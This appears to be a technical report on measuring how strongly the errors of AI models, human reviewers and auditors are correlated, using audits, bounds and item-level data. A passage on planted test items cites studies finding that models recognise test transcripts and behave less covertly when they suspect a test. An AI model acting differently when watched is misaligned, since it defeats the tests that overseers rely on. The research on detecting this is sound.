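When the sources belong to different companies, each company usually sees only its own decisions. In an example from Toups and colleagues, three employers consider the same ten excellent candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If they all reject the same two, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different two, everyone gets at least two offers. Each employer's records look the same in both cases, because it has rejected two of the ten.

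A regulator that collected the employers' error rates couldn't tell the difference either. It would need to match the same candidate across all three companies, using personal data that the companies have legal and commercial reasons not to share. It would also need to know which rejected candidates were good, but a company can see only how the people it hires perform. The 20 simulated firms in Kim and colleagues' study of hiring are a useful substitute for real ones because the researchers could see every firm's ranking of every applicant.

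Companies also have little reason to combine their records. Toups and colleagues note that no single company is responsible for the people whom every company fails, so none has an incentive to act alone. An applicant might know that three employers rejected her without knowing that all three were wrong.

### One source sees another's answer

Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer on a software team each misjudge 10% of proposed code changes. When they work separately, their errors are independent and they agree on 82% of the changes. Then the team starts showing the human reviewer the AI's verdict first, and she accepts it without checking on a random 30% of the changes.

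Her own error rate is still 10%, but she and the AI now agree on 87.4% of the changes, and phi has risen from 0 to 0.3. Of every 100 changes that the AI misjudges, she used to repeat the mistake on 10 and now repeats it on 37. The team might welcome the greater agreement, although it means that her review catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

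The team's records would look the same if she had never seen the AI's verdicts but had some of the same blind spots. The team could distinguish the AI's influence from shared blind spots only if it recorded what she saw before she decided. Seeing the AI's verdicts also hides errors if the team treats her verdicts as the right answers, because the 37 mistakes she repeated then count as correct decisions by both reviewers.

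AI systems also influence one another, as in the experiment where one retail or financial agent passed its output to another. In a company's live system, such a chain may include search tools, several models and ordinary software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which examines 150 incidents in live systems, argues that monitoring each component separately is not enough to deal with failures at the boundaries between them. It also notes that earlier studies of failures in single deployed models didn't examine how errors pass between components.

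Sources can also fail together because they depend on the same equipment. *Compound AI System Reliability* cites an analysis of 705 failures reported by users of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, 45.7% of which came from the surrounding software and infrastructure rather than from defects in the models. Two models that make unrelated mistakes will still both fail to answer if the data centre they share loses power. A benchmark that compares saved answers leaves out such failures.

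### Ordinary days say little about unusual ones

Some shared failures happen mostly on a few bad days. Suppose that on an ordinary day, two fraud detectors each miss 1% of fraudulent payments independently, so both miss one in 10,000. On one day in a hundred, at random, criminals try a new method. Each detector then misses 50% of fraudulent payments, and 45% get past both.

If the number of fraudulent payments is the same every day, phi is 0.30 over the long run. But a 30-day trial with perfect labels has a 74% chance of including no bad days, and phi would then be about 0. With exactly one bad day, it would be about 0.56. The trial is therefore unlikely to produce a phi close to 0.30, no matter how many payments it covers, because all the shared misses on a bad day have the same cause. Even the long-run figure would not show that the bank's two detectors together miss almost half of the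 fraud on a bad day.

Good results on ordinary patients don't show how AI systems would perform on unusual cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven systems 32 difficult cases based on real patients. All seven failed 11 of the cases, and all seven solved only one. On average, two systems had the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of the cases, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Because these were edge cases, the results don't show how often the systems would fail together on ordinary patients.

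### What researchers have measured in deployed systems

The study by Toups and colleagues is probably the closest thing to a measurement of shared error among competing commercial products. It used an earlier audit of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ on eleven standard datasets, which covered three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and judging whether a text was positive or negative. Three services attempted each task. On every dataset, all three were wrong on the same item more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The last column below shows that expected rate, which is the product of the three services' error rates.

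| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
| FER+ (facial emotions) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| IMDB (positive or negative text) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| SHOP (positive or negative text) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.09% |

Some of the excess may come from ambiguous items or wrong labels. Ten people labelled each face in FER+, and all three services failed more often on the faces that the labellers disagreed about. But the services also jointly failed on some faces that all or most labellers agreed on. Toups and colleagues calculated that if difficulty alone explained the results, about a quarter of the items would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average, which they consider extreme. They couldn't test whether shared training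 data or components were responsible, because they knew too little about how the companies built the services.

They also compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists' results coincided more than the models' did, so replacing a second model with a second doctor wouldn't necessarily have made the errors more independent. The models' results varied more with skin tone, however. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. An average over all patients would have hidden this difference.

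The diagnoses for these images came from biopsies, so they are reliable. But the dataset couldn't include a lesion that no doctor thought worth a biopsy, even if it was malignant.

The study tested commercial services that were in real use, but the test items were not their customers' requests. The results date from 2020 to 2022, before companies widely adopted today's language models. No later study seems to have measured error correlation among competing AI systems on live requests. Published estimates for current models come almost entirely from benchmarks and experiments.

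### What financial authorities can see

Financial authorities take the risk seriously but have little data on it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (October 2025), members warned that if many institutions used similar models, even from different vendors, their errors could be correlated and flaws could spread quickly between them. They gave the example of firms that use the same AI models to help write code and end up with very similar programs. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned in August 2026 that the financial sector's dependence on a handful of technology providers could undermine confidence in the whole market (Seers, 2026, *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*).

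The Board's survey of early 2025 found that authorities were measuring little of this. It received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Only a few respondents collected data on whether AI was causing firms to act in similar ways, for example by looking for correlated market movements. A few asked firms to rank the risk from herding and common models against other risks. Fewer than half collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Respondents also found it hard to monitor AI suppliers outside the scope of financial supervision.

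An annual survey would miss a failure that lasts a morning. At the consortium's June 2026 meeting, members distinguished problems that spread within minutes, such as a provider outage, from correlated errors that build up gradually across firms. They noted that the gradual errors may become apparent only when someone compares the firms.

Correlated market movements don't show whether AI systems share errors. If two banks' models sell the same bond on the same morning, both sales may be correct because the borrower is in trouble.

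## How much can a partial set of right answers recover?

A few hundred right answers can be enough to estimate how strongly two models' errors are correlated, if the items are a random sample and shared errors aren't too rare. If the items were chosen another way, the right answers usually leave a wide range of possible values for the correlation, unless the observer adds assumptions.

### Checking a random sample of agreed answers

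Suppose two models answer 100,000 yes-or-no items and agree on 95,000. A company draws 600 of the agreed items at random, finds the right answers, and sees that the models were wrong on 12, or 2%. At that rate, the models share an estimated 1,900 errors across all the agreed items. Another random 600 might have contained more errors or fewer, so the company should also report a range. The usual 95% interval for 12 errors in 600 is about 1.0% to 3.5%, or roughly 1,000 to 3,300 shared errors.

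To calculate phi, the company also needs each model's error rate. Exactly one model is wrong on each of the 5,000 disagreements. If these errors split evenly, each model is wrong on 1,900 + 2,500 = 4,400 items, or 4.4%. The earlier formula relating phi to disagreement then gives

phi = 1 − 0.05 / (2 × 0.044 × 0.956) = 0.41.

The ends of the range for shared errors give phi values of 0.26 and 0.54. Without the audit, phi could have been anywhere between −0.03 and 0.90. Auditing four times as many items and finding four times as many errors would halve phi's range, to about 0.33 to 0.47.

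Instead of assuming an even split, the company can check a second random sample, drawn from the disagreements. On a yes-or-no item, the right answer shows which model was wrong. If the first model was wrong on 70 of 100 sampled disagreements, the error rates would be about 5.4% and 3.4%, and phi would be 0.42. Even if the first model was wrong on every disagreement, phi would be only 0.51. In this example, the split matters less than the number of shared errors, so most of the checking should go to items where the models agree.

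Checking disagreements is more important when items have more than two possible answers, because models can all be wrong and still disagree. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 items but gave the same answer on only 29 of them. An audit of unanimous answers would have missed the other 22.

A random audit of just 50 of this panel's 319 unanimous answers would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one shared error.

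### When errors are rare

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many errors it finds, not on how many items it covers. The table assumes that the two models have the same error rate and that the company audits items at random from the whole collection, including those on which the models disagree.

| Error rate of each model | Shared errors expected in 1,000 items if independent | Shared errors expected in 1,000 items if phi is 0.4 | Items needed to expect three shared errors if phi is 0.4 |
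|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 46 | 65 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 8 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.4 | 7,500 |

The entries use a shared-error rate of p² + phi × p(1 − p), which follows from the definition of phi. At an error rate of 2%, an audit of 1,000 items can easily distinguish independence from a phi of 0.4, because a phi of 0.4 would produce about eight shared errors on average, and that many would be very unlikely if the errors were independent. At 0.1%, the same audit would probably find no shared errors in either case. If an audit is large enough that the expected number of shared errors is three, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but three are far too few to estimate phi precisely.

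An audit that finds no errors can still put a useful upper limit on phi if the models disagree often enough. If the company checks 600 agreed items and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the models disagree on 5,000 of the 100,000 items, split evenly, phi can then be at most 0.13. But if they disagree on only 100, phi could be as high as 0.91. The company would then know that shared errors are rare, but not whether the second model catches most of the first one's mistakes or hardly any.

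### Right answers for selected items

Chang and Zhang's example shows how much a company can learn from answers it already has. Three AI reviewers nominated 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accepted 120 of the 200. The venue wants to know the recall, meaning the share of all acceptable papers that the reviewers found.

Recall is 100% if none of the other 800 papers are acceptable, and 120/920, or 13%, if all of them are. The experts' verdicts on the nominated papers are compatible with any recall in that range.

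A record of who nominated each accepted paper can narrow the range through capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a population from the overlap between separate samples. Biologists use it to count animals. If a second catch contains few of the animals they marked in the first, the population must be large, assuming marked and unmarked animals are equally easy to catch.

Consider the acceptable papers that the third reviewer didn't nominate. The first reviewer alone found 30, the second alone found 30, both found 6, and neither found some unknown number, m. The second reviewer therefore found 6 of the first one's 36 papers, or one in six. If the two reviewers' finds are independent, the second should also have found one in six of the papers that the first missed:

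30 / (30 + m) = 1/6, so m = 150.

In general, m is the product of the two "found by one only" counts divided by the "found by both" count. Here that is 30 × 30/6 = 150.

Because independence is in doubt, Chang and Zhang make the weaker assumption that the reviewers' finds are not negatively dependent, meaning that each reviewer is at least as likely to find a paper the other found as one the other missed. Under this assumption, the second reviewer found at most one in six of the papers that the first missed, so m is at least 150 and recall is at most 120/270, or 44%. Recall can still be as low as 13%, because papers that no reviewer would nominate don't affect the overlap.

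The assumption is reasonable if some papers are easier for every reviewer to recognise as good. It can fail if the reviewers are specialists. If one nominates mostly theoretical papers and another mostly experimental ones, their lists will barely overlap, even if together they miss very few good papers. In that case, Chang and Zhang advise applying the method separately within each specialism where the assumption holds.

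The figure of 150 is a minimum, and as an estimate it could be far too low. The two fraud detectors discussed earlier caught 720 fraudulent payments in common, and each caught 80 that the other missed. The formula gives 80 × 80/720, or about 9 shared misses, when there were actually 120. Nine is correct as a minimum but not much help. Using it as an estimate means assuming that the detectors' misses are uncorrelated, when that correlation is what the bank wants to measure.

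A random audit avoids this problem. Chang and Zhang calculate that if experts review a random 192 of the 800 papers that nobody nominated, the venue can estimate how many acceptable papers the reviewers missed to within 50 papers, or five percentage points of the whole collection, with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on how many reviewers there are. If the experts would accept 43 of the 192, the venue would estimate that the reviewers missed about 180 acceptable papers.

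The same evidence gives the error correlation. Among the acceptable papers, phi between the first two reviewers' misses is (m − 42)/(3(m + 66)), which increases with m.

| Evidence | Acceptable papers missed | Recall | Phi between the first two reviewers' misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on nominated papers | 0 to 800 | 13% to 100% | −0.21 to 0.29 |
| Overlap, assuming no negative dependence | 150 to 800 | 13% to 44% | 0.17 to 0.29 |
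| Random audit that accepts 43 of 192 | about 130 to 230 | 34% to 48% | 0.15 to 0.21 |

The audit can also test the assumption behind the second row. If the reviewers missed at least 150 acceptable papers, the 192 audited papers should contain 36 or more on average. Finding only ten would be strong evidence that the reviewers' finds were negatively dependent.

The venue might prefer to spend its money on a fourth AI reviewer. If the reviewers are interchangeable, the fourth can be expected to add at most 30 acceptable papers, because each of the first three found 30 that the other two missed, and the fourth would have to find papers that all three missed. Adding a fourth reviewer would probably require fewer expert reviews than the audit, but it wouldn't show how many papers all four had missed.

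### Bounds from tests of separate models

If a company knows how often each model is wrong but has never tested the models on the same items, the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits give the range of possible shared error. Suppose one model errs on 10% of items and another on 20%. They can both be wrong on at most 10% of items, because the first model errs on only 10%. They might also never be wrong together, because the two error rates add up to less than 100%. Phi could therefore be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.67. If the error rates were 60% and 70%, both models would have to be wrong on at least 30% of items.

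For n sources, the rate at which all of them are wrong is at most the lowest error rate and at least the sum of the error rates minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. The same limits apply to success rates. If four agents each succeed on 90% of tasks, all four succeed on between 60% and 90%. If each succeeds on 75%, the lower limit is zero, because their failures could cover every task without overlapping.

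Testing some of the sources together narrows these limits. In the earlier example of three sources with error rates of 10%, if we knew only those rates, all three could be wrong together on up to 10% of items. Knowing that each pair is wrong together on 1% of items lowers that limit to 1%.

For larger groups, a computer can do this by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints. Four agents, for example, have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The unknowns are the rates of these patterns, which can't be negative and must add up to 100%. Each measured rate, such as how often two agents both succeed, is the sum of some of the unknowns. The program searches all the combinations of pattern rates that fit the measurements.

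Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four copies of one Mistral model on 717 tasks. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks, but the program didn't use that figure. It calculated a range of 50.8% to 55.7% from the success rates of individual agents and pairs, and a range of 52.7% to 53.4% when it also used the rates for groups of three. Both ranges assume that the measured rates are exact.

Measured rates are never exact, so the researchers also calculated a certified floor, which the true rate of joint success should exceed with 95% confidence. They put a confidence interval around each measurement and found the lowest rate of joint success consistent with all the intervals. Adding the groups of three raised the floor from 0.2455 to 0.4116. More measurements don't always raise the floor, because each interval then has to be wider to keep the same overall confidence.

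These are floors on joint success, but the same method can also put a ceiling on joint failure. If the success rates for every group of one, two and three agents are known exactly, any change in the rate at which all four succeed changes the rate at which all four fail by the same amount. The second range above is 0.7 percentage points wide, so the range for joint failure is too.

When a company has run every source on the same audited items, it should count the joint failures or successes directly. For the 717 tasks, this count gives a floor of about 0.50. The linear program is more useful when the company has tested pairs or groups of three but never the full set. It becomes impractical for large pools, since thirty sources have more than a billion possible patterns of success and failure.

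### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that replacing these wide limits with a statistical model of how failures depend on one another can produce a confident but wrong answer. They also show that collecting more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

They tested a common model in which a single hidden, normally distributed factor makes all the agents more or less likely to succeed. For their earlier example of three agents with success rates of 60%, the model implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. But data on individual agents and pairs can't rule out a true figure as low as 33.0%.

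The researchers simulated both cases and used the fitted model to calculate a lower bound that was supposed to be below the true value 95% of the time. When the model was correct, the bound worked as intended. In the other case, where the true value was 33.0%, the bound was valid in 36% of trials with 250 tasks, 7% with 500 and 1% with 2,000. It failed more often with more tasks because the margin for sampling error shrank while the model's estimate stayed about six percentage points too high. The lower bound from the linear program was valid in every trial.

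The failing case was the worst one compatible with the data, chosen to show that the problem can occur, so the simulation doesn't establish how often fitted models mislead people in practice. An earlier version of the experiment reported a similar failure using data for which the model was correct. The researchers acknowledged the mistake, and the failure disappeared when they reran that version. The mathematical argument is still sound. I'd use a fitted model to suggest what to measure next, but not to certify that a system is safe.

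### Adding a model's judgments to an audit

Checking answers is expensive, so a company might ask another AI model to look for errors in all 95,000 agreed answers. Treating that model's judgments as the truth would bring its mistakes into the estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that uses a small set of right answers to correct a large set of predictions. The method requires no assumptions about how the predicting model works.

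For an average such as the share of agreed answers that are wrong, a common version of the estimate is

error rate in the audit + w × (judge's flag rate on unaudited items − judge's flag rate on audited items),

where w is the weight given to the judge. Because the audited items are a random sample, the judge should flag about the same share of both groups, whatever its biases. Any difference suggests that the audit happened to contain unusually many or few errors. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

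Suppose the judge flags 18 of the 600 audited answers (3.0%), including 9 of the 12 that are wrong, and 3.4% of the unaudited ones. The audited answers probably contain a slightly smaller share of errors than the unaudited ones, because the judge flagged them less often. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises by half the 0.4-point difference, from 2.0% to 2.2%, or about 2,100 shared errors.

The improvement in precision depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's flags and the truth. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when there are many unaudited items, the judge reduces the number of right answers needed by a fraction of about ρ². Here ρ² is 0.36, so the 600 audited answers give about the same precision as 940 would without a judge. This gain requires a good choice of weight for the judge's flags. With a weight of 1, the judge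 would make the estimate slightly less precise, even though its verdicts are right on 98% of the audited answers.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can multiply the value of randomly sampled right answers by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the answers it is judging, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the audit. This limit applies in the example, where the judge's verdicts and the agreed answers are both right 98% of the time. At best, when errors are rare, such a judge catches every error but wrongly flags about as many right answers.

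Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on two benchmarks. With yes-or-no verdicts, the maximum savings were below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The tests used models from 2024, but the mathematical limit also applies to newer ones. A judge can do better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

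A judge that shares the two models' errors is particularly unhelpful. If it caught only 3 of the 12 errors and flagged 9 right answers, ρ² would fall to 0.06 and the audit would be worth only about 635 answers. The estimate would still be unbiased, but almost all the information would come from the human checks. A judge can be unhelpful even if it usually agrees with human checkers. In this example, a judge that flagged a random 2% of answers would match the truth 96% of the time but add no information.

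*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends finding a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4. In the paper's simulations, a judge at that level made human labels about 1.5 times as valuable. With weaker judges, the benefit may be very small. In an experiment in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), models' preferences were only weakly correlated with people's, and the standard method brought a marginal improvement. Using the predictions selectively, where they were more likely to match human preferences, worked better.

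A company can also use model judgments to choose which items people check. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes versions that divide items into groups or check more of the items on which the judge is uncertain. Suppose a third model disagrees with 5,000 of the 95,000 agreed answers, and 20% of these disputed answers are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Checking 110 disputed answers and 490 others, then scaling up each group separately, would be as precise as checking about 880 at random. Checking 300 from each group would be as precise as checking only about 630 at random, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 90,000 undisputed answers. If the company checked only disputed answers, it would miss the 900 shared errors among the rest.

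### When the checker is wrong too

These calculations assume that the auditors find the right answers. When shared errors are rare, even a careful auditor's mistakes can have a large effect. An auditor who wrongly rejects 1% of right answers will report about six false errors in an audit of 600, half of the 12 in the example.

Hanada and Futami use a standard correction for this. Let a be the chance that the checker rejects a right answer and b the chance that she rejects a wrong one. If she rejects a share r of the audited answers, the estimated true error rate is

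(r − a) / (b − a).

The table shows how much the conclusion from the same 12 reported errors depends on the checker's accuracy.

| Right answers she wrongly rejects | Wrong answers she catches | Estimated shared errors in 95,000 agreed answers | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,900 | 0.41 |
| 1% | 80% | 1,200 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 80% | 0 | −0.03 |
| 0% | 50% | 3,800 | 0.58 |

The last row could describe a checker who is drawn to the same wrong answers as the models, or who sees their verdicts before making her own. Her mistakes hide shared errors, whereas the false rejections in the two middle rows add spurious ones. Auditing more items reduces the sampling error in each estimate but doesn't show which row is correct. Hanada and Futami note that averaging several checkers' answers or taking their majority vote doesn't generally remove the bias.

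The company therefore needs to measure the checker's error rates, ideally on items whose answers it has established more reliably. This can take many items. On 500 answers known to be right, a checker who wrongly rejects 1% will make about five mistakes and one who wrongly rejects 2% will make about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly estimates AI judges' error rates from a small labelled sample and allows for those estimates in the final test.

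If the company has no reliable answers, it can use two checkers and two groups of items, as in Hui and Walter's method for medical tests. This again requires assuming that the checkers err independently among items with the same right answer. The correction also assumes that a checker is equally likely to err on every such item, which is doubtful if some are much harder than others.

False rejections are easier to correct than missed errors. An expert can re-examine the 12 rejected answers in an afternoon, perhaps by phoning the suppliers, and restore any that were right. To find missed errors, the expert would have to re-examine a random sample of the 588 answers the checker accepted. If the checker missed three errors, a sample of 100 would have about a 57% chance of containing none of them.

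## What would make shared error measurable in practice?

An operator can measure shared error in its own system by running several models on the same random sample of live items, storing each output before anyone sees the others, and finding the right answer to every item in the sample. Comparing systems across companies is harder because developers, benchmark authors and competitors would have to release records they often keep private.

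### Running several models on the same items

Suppose a company receives 100,000 invoices a month and sends each one to a single model. It could also send a random 1,000 of them to three other models, without acting on their answers. That adds 3,000 model calls a month, so if every call costs the same, the bill rises by 3%.

Human checking costs far more than running the models. At ten minutes per invoice, a person needs 167 hours to find the right answers for 1,000 invoices. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which a panel of AI models must approve any change an AI agent proposes to a company's cloud computing systems. In the prototype, seven models together cost about eight cents to review one high-risk change, or about $80 for a thousand.

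Confidentiality is a stronger objection than price, because the company would be sending its customers' documents to more outside firms. He and Yu suggest using local models or removing sensitive details first, though removing details may make some items harder to judge. Agents that take actions are difficult to compare because two agents can't both cancel the same order. The company would have to run the second agent in a copy of its system, or compare only the next action each agent proposes, which would miss errors that build up over several steps.

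### Recording outputs before contact

In He and Yu's design, each reviewing model runs in an isolated container and can't communicate with the others. It signs a record of its verdict that includes a digital fingerprint of the proposal and the evidence, so an auditor can later confirm which model approved what. But all the models read the evidence and reasons supplied by the proposing agent, so a misleading log could mislead the entire panel. An operator could estimate this effect by withholding the agent's reasons from the panel on a random sample of proposals.

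The operator also needs to keep each model's own output. Chang and Zhang advise letting the models flag items separately and logging which model flagged each one. If a system stores or acts on only a combined score, an item that one model correctly flagged may fall below the threshold and go unchecked.

When the reviewer is a person, Ghanem recommends recording her judgment before she sees the machine's verdict. This takes away the machine's help, so a team may want to do it only for a random sample. In the earlier code-review example, the reviewer would repeat 10% of the AI's mistakes when its verdict was hidden and 37% when she saw it first. The difference measures the AI's influence. If she repeated 25% with the verdict hidden, while still erring on 10% of all changes, she and the AI would also share blind spots. Ghanem predicts that showing the verdict first increases the correlation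 between errors, but presents this as a hypothesis to test in a direct experiment.

### Planting items with known answers

An operator can avoid waiting for right answers by mixing items whose answers it already knows into the live ones. Ghanem proposes a version of this for AI models that write and review code. The reviewing model checks code that contains both the writing model's own flaws and flaws that someone planted independently. If it misses 10% of the planted flaws but 30% of the writing model's own, the coincident-failure ratio is 3. An operator that used only planted flaws would measure the 10% miss rate but wouldn't detect the dependence between the two models' errors. Someone still has to find the writing model's own flaws by other means, so audits are still needed.

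Planted items may also differ from real work. A company is more likely to have settled answers for old invoices that somebody questioned, and invented invoices contain only the tricks their author thought of. The mix of easy and hard items must match the mix in live work, because phi depends on it.

Another concern is that models may recognise planted items. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The results imply that a model shown one transcript of each kind would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Within each of the three closed-source families, the newest model did best. The study did not measure whether models consider the question unprompted or behave differently when they recognise a test.

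There is some evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour, while introducing the idea that it was in a test led to less. Those experiments didn't concern ordinary mistakes, but if several models took extra care over invoices that looked planted, the operator would probably underestimate how often they fail together on real ones.

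The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If the tasks are the same in testing and real use, they should cause similar suspicion in both, and the test can still represent real use. A planted invoice should therefore arrive through the usual channel, with a plausible date and supplier. The operator can test the disguise by asking a model to pick the planted invoices out of a mixed batch. If the items contain AI-written text, the same model should write both the planted and the live text, because Li and colleagues found that a transcript's author affected whether models took it for a test.

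The company must also make sure nobody pays a planted invoice, and it must do this without adding a marker the models can see. Ghanem recommends keeping such items secret and replacing them regularly, because anyone who learns them can tune a system to pass.

### Checking answers that nobody doubts

Operators have a good reason to check disagreements first. On yes-or-no items, every check of a disagreement finds an error, while the earlier audit of agreed answers found errors in 12 of 600. A manager who judges checkers by how many errors they correct will assign them to disagreements.

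Suppose a company can check 600 items a month. If it checks only disagreements, it corrects 600 errors a month. If it reserves 100 of those checks for randomly chosen agreed answers, it corrects about 502, or about 98 fewer. After six months, it has a sample of 600 agreed answers from which it can estimate the shared errors, which it can't do by checking only disagreements.

The company should fix the reserve in advance and let a random number generator choose the items, because checkers who choose for themselves tend to pick suspicious ones. A client or outside auditor could ask how many answers that no one had doubted the company checked and how it chose them.

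### Repeating the measurement

Ghanem recommends measuring shared error again whenever either model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes, and reporting each class of fault separately. A model that reviews code may be independent of the model that wrote it on memory errors but not on access-control errors.

Full audits for every case would be expensive. Three models that each change four times a year produce 12 updates. If the company ran 600 checks on each of five kinds of document after every update, it would need 36,000 checks a year, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

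A frozen set of items takes much less work, because people label it only once. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes such a set for monitoring an AI judge whose provider may update it without notice. The items and their human labels never change, so a lasting shift in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge. A shift in its scores on live items could also come from a change in the system it grades.

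*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes a sample log of this kind. Chance-corrected agreement with human labels starts at 0.61. It falls to 0.58 after a model update, which counts as a pass, and to 0.53 after a later change in numerical precision, which triggers a warning.

The operator should log joint errors as well as accuracy, because two models can start to share more errors without any change in their accuracy. Suppose both models are wrong on 50 of 500 frozen items before and after an update, but the number of items they both get wrong rises from 10 to 30. Phi then rises from 0.11 to 0.56. The operator should pay for a new random audit when joint errors change, and occasionally even when the frozen results are stable, because live items change as suppliers and fraudsters change.

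Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a company runs 12 independent tests a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 46% chance of at least one. Bhardwaj and colleagues developed a method for certifying a multi-agent system's reliability that remains valid however often the operator checks the results. In their tests, it wrongly certified a system less than 5% of the time. Monitoring error correlation would require a similar allowance for repeated checks.

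### Publishing item-by-item results

Goel and colleagues call on researchers to release each model's answer to every question along with the model's benchmark score. Anyone with two models' individual answers can calculate how correlated their errors are, which can't be done from the overall scores because they are consistent with a wide range of correlations. Kim and colleagues could compare hundreds of models because two leaderboards made such answers available.

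*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing item-level data should be the norm. Its archive, OpenEval, has 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items in a common format. Evaluators already have the responses when they calculate a score, so the extra work is mostly converting, checking and uploading them. Maintaining a shared archive also requires continuing funding.

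The main objection to publishing questions is that developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores meaningless. The paper suggests withholding some questions, giving access only to verified users, or publishing after a delay. A benchmark owner could also release only the question numbers, the options each model chose and the correct options. Outsiders could then calculate phi and the rate of identical wrong answers without seeing the questions, but they couldn't check the answer key.

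Seeing the questions can also help explain why models share errors. OpenEval's creators analysed 1,000 simple deduction questions about which animal another animal fears. The questions fell into three groups that mostly matched the right answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep". This suggests a model's score depended partly on which animals it tended to name. Two models that favoured "wolf" would then share errors for a reason unrelated to deduction.

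Researchers can also use the archive to flag questions that generally strong models get wrong more often than weak ones do. As with the disputed MMStar questions, the cause may be a wrong answer key or a shared mistake, so experts should recheck the flagged questions instead of deleting them.

### Pooling records between companies

Benchmark archives don't show how often competing companies' live systems fail the same person. To find out, a regulator or other third party could collect a coded customer identifier, the decision, the date and the model version from each company, then publish only combined counts. This would require legal authority, secure storage and staff. Companies could reasonably object that the records reveal how they do business, and that someone might identify customers by combining the coded records with other details.

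Pooling employers' records would show whether some rejections were correct. If one employer rejects an applicant and another hires her, the second employer's records show how well she did. But no employer has such a record for an applicant they all rejected, so the pooled records would still miss every case in which they were all wrong.

A regulator could avoid matching customers across companies by sending every company the same test cases. For example, it could submit 500 fictitious loan applications to each lender's system and compare the decisions with answers that experts had agreed on in advance. The companies wouldn't have to share customer data, but the regulator would need access to their systems and would face the same problems as anyone who plants items.

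### What to assume in the meantime

Without such data, an operator has to decide how much to trust agreement between models. If the three models in the earlier panel are each right 90% of the time, a unanimous verdict is wrong 0.14% of the time when their errors are independent and 10% of the time when they always err together. If a check costs $10 and always finds the right answer, the operator should check a verdict whenever the expected loss from leaving it unchecked is more than $10.

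| Cost of a wrong answer | Expected loss if errors are independent | Expected loss if models always err together | Cost of wrongly assuming independence | Cost of wrongly assuming complete dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.03 | $2 | $0 | $0 |
| $200 | $0.27 | $20 | $10 | $9.73 |
| $2,000 | $2.74 | $200 | $190 | $7.26 |

Assuming that errors are independent rather than completely dependent changes the decision to check only if a wrong answer costs between $100 and about $7,300. Below that range, a $10 check is never worth buying, and above it, the check is worth buying even if the errors are independent. Within the range, wrongly assuming complete dependence wastes at most $10 per check, while wrongly assuming independence can cost hundreds of dollars per verdict.

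Assuming that errors are independent is simple and requires no data on joint errors. This may be reasonable for a language model paired with an ordinary program that checks the arithmetic, since Ghanem expects such tools not to share a model's blind spots on the faults they cover. It is a poor assumption for a group of language models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the error correlations between forecasting models from three companies ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and their average was no lower without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. By Kish's formula, the three forecasts were worth about 1.2 independent ones.

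He and Yu's system treats the correlation between models from the same family as high, up to 1, unless test data justify a lower figure. Two models can't serve on the same panel if their correlation exceeds a limit, which is stricter for riskier changes. If the system can't assemble a suitable panel, it rejects the change or escalates it. This policy has the advantage of making operators produce evidence before they rely on similar models, but it will delay some safe changes or require operators to pay for other models.

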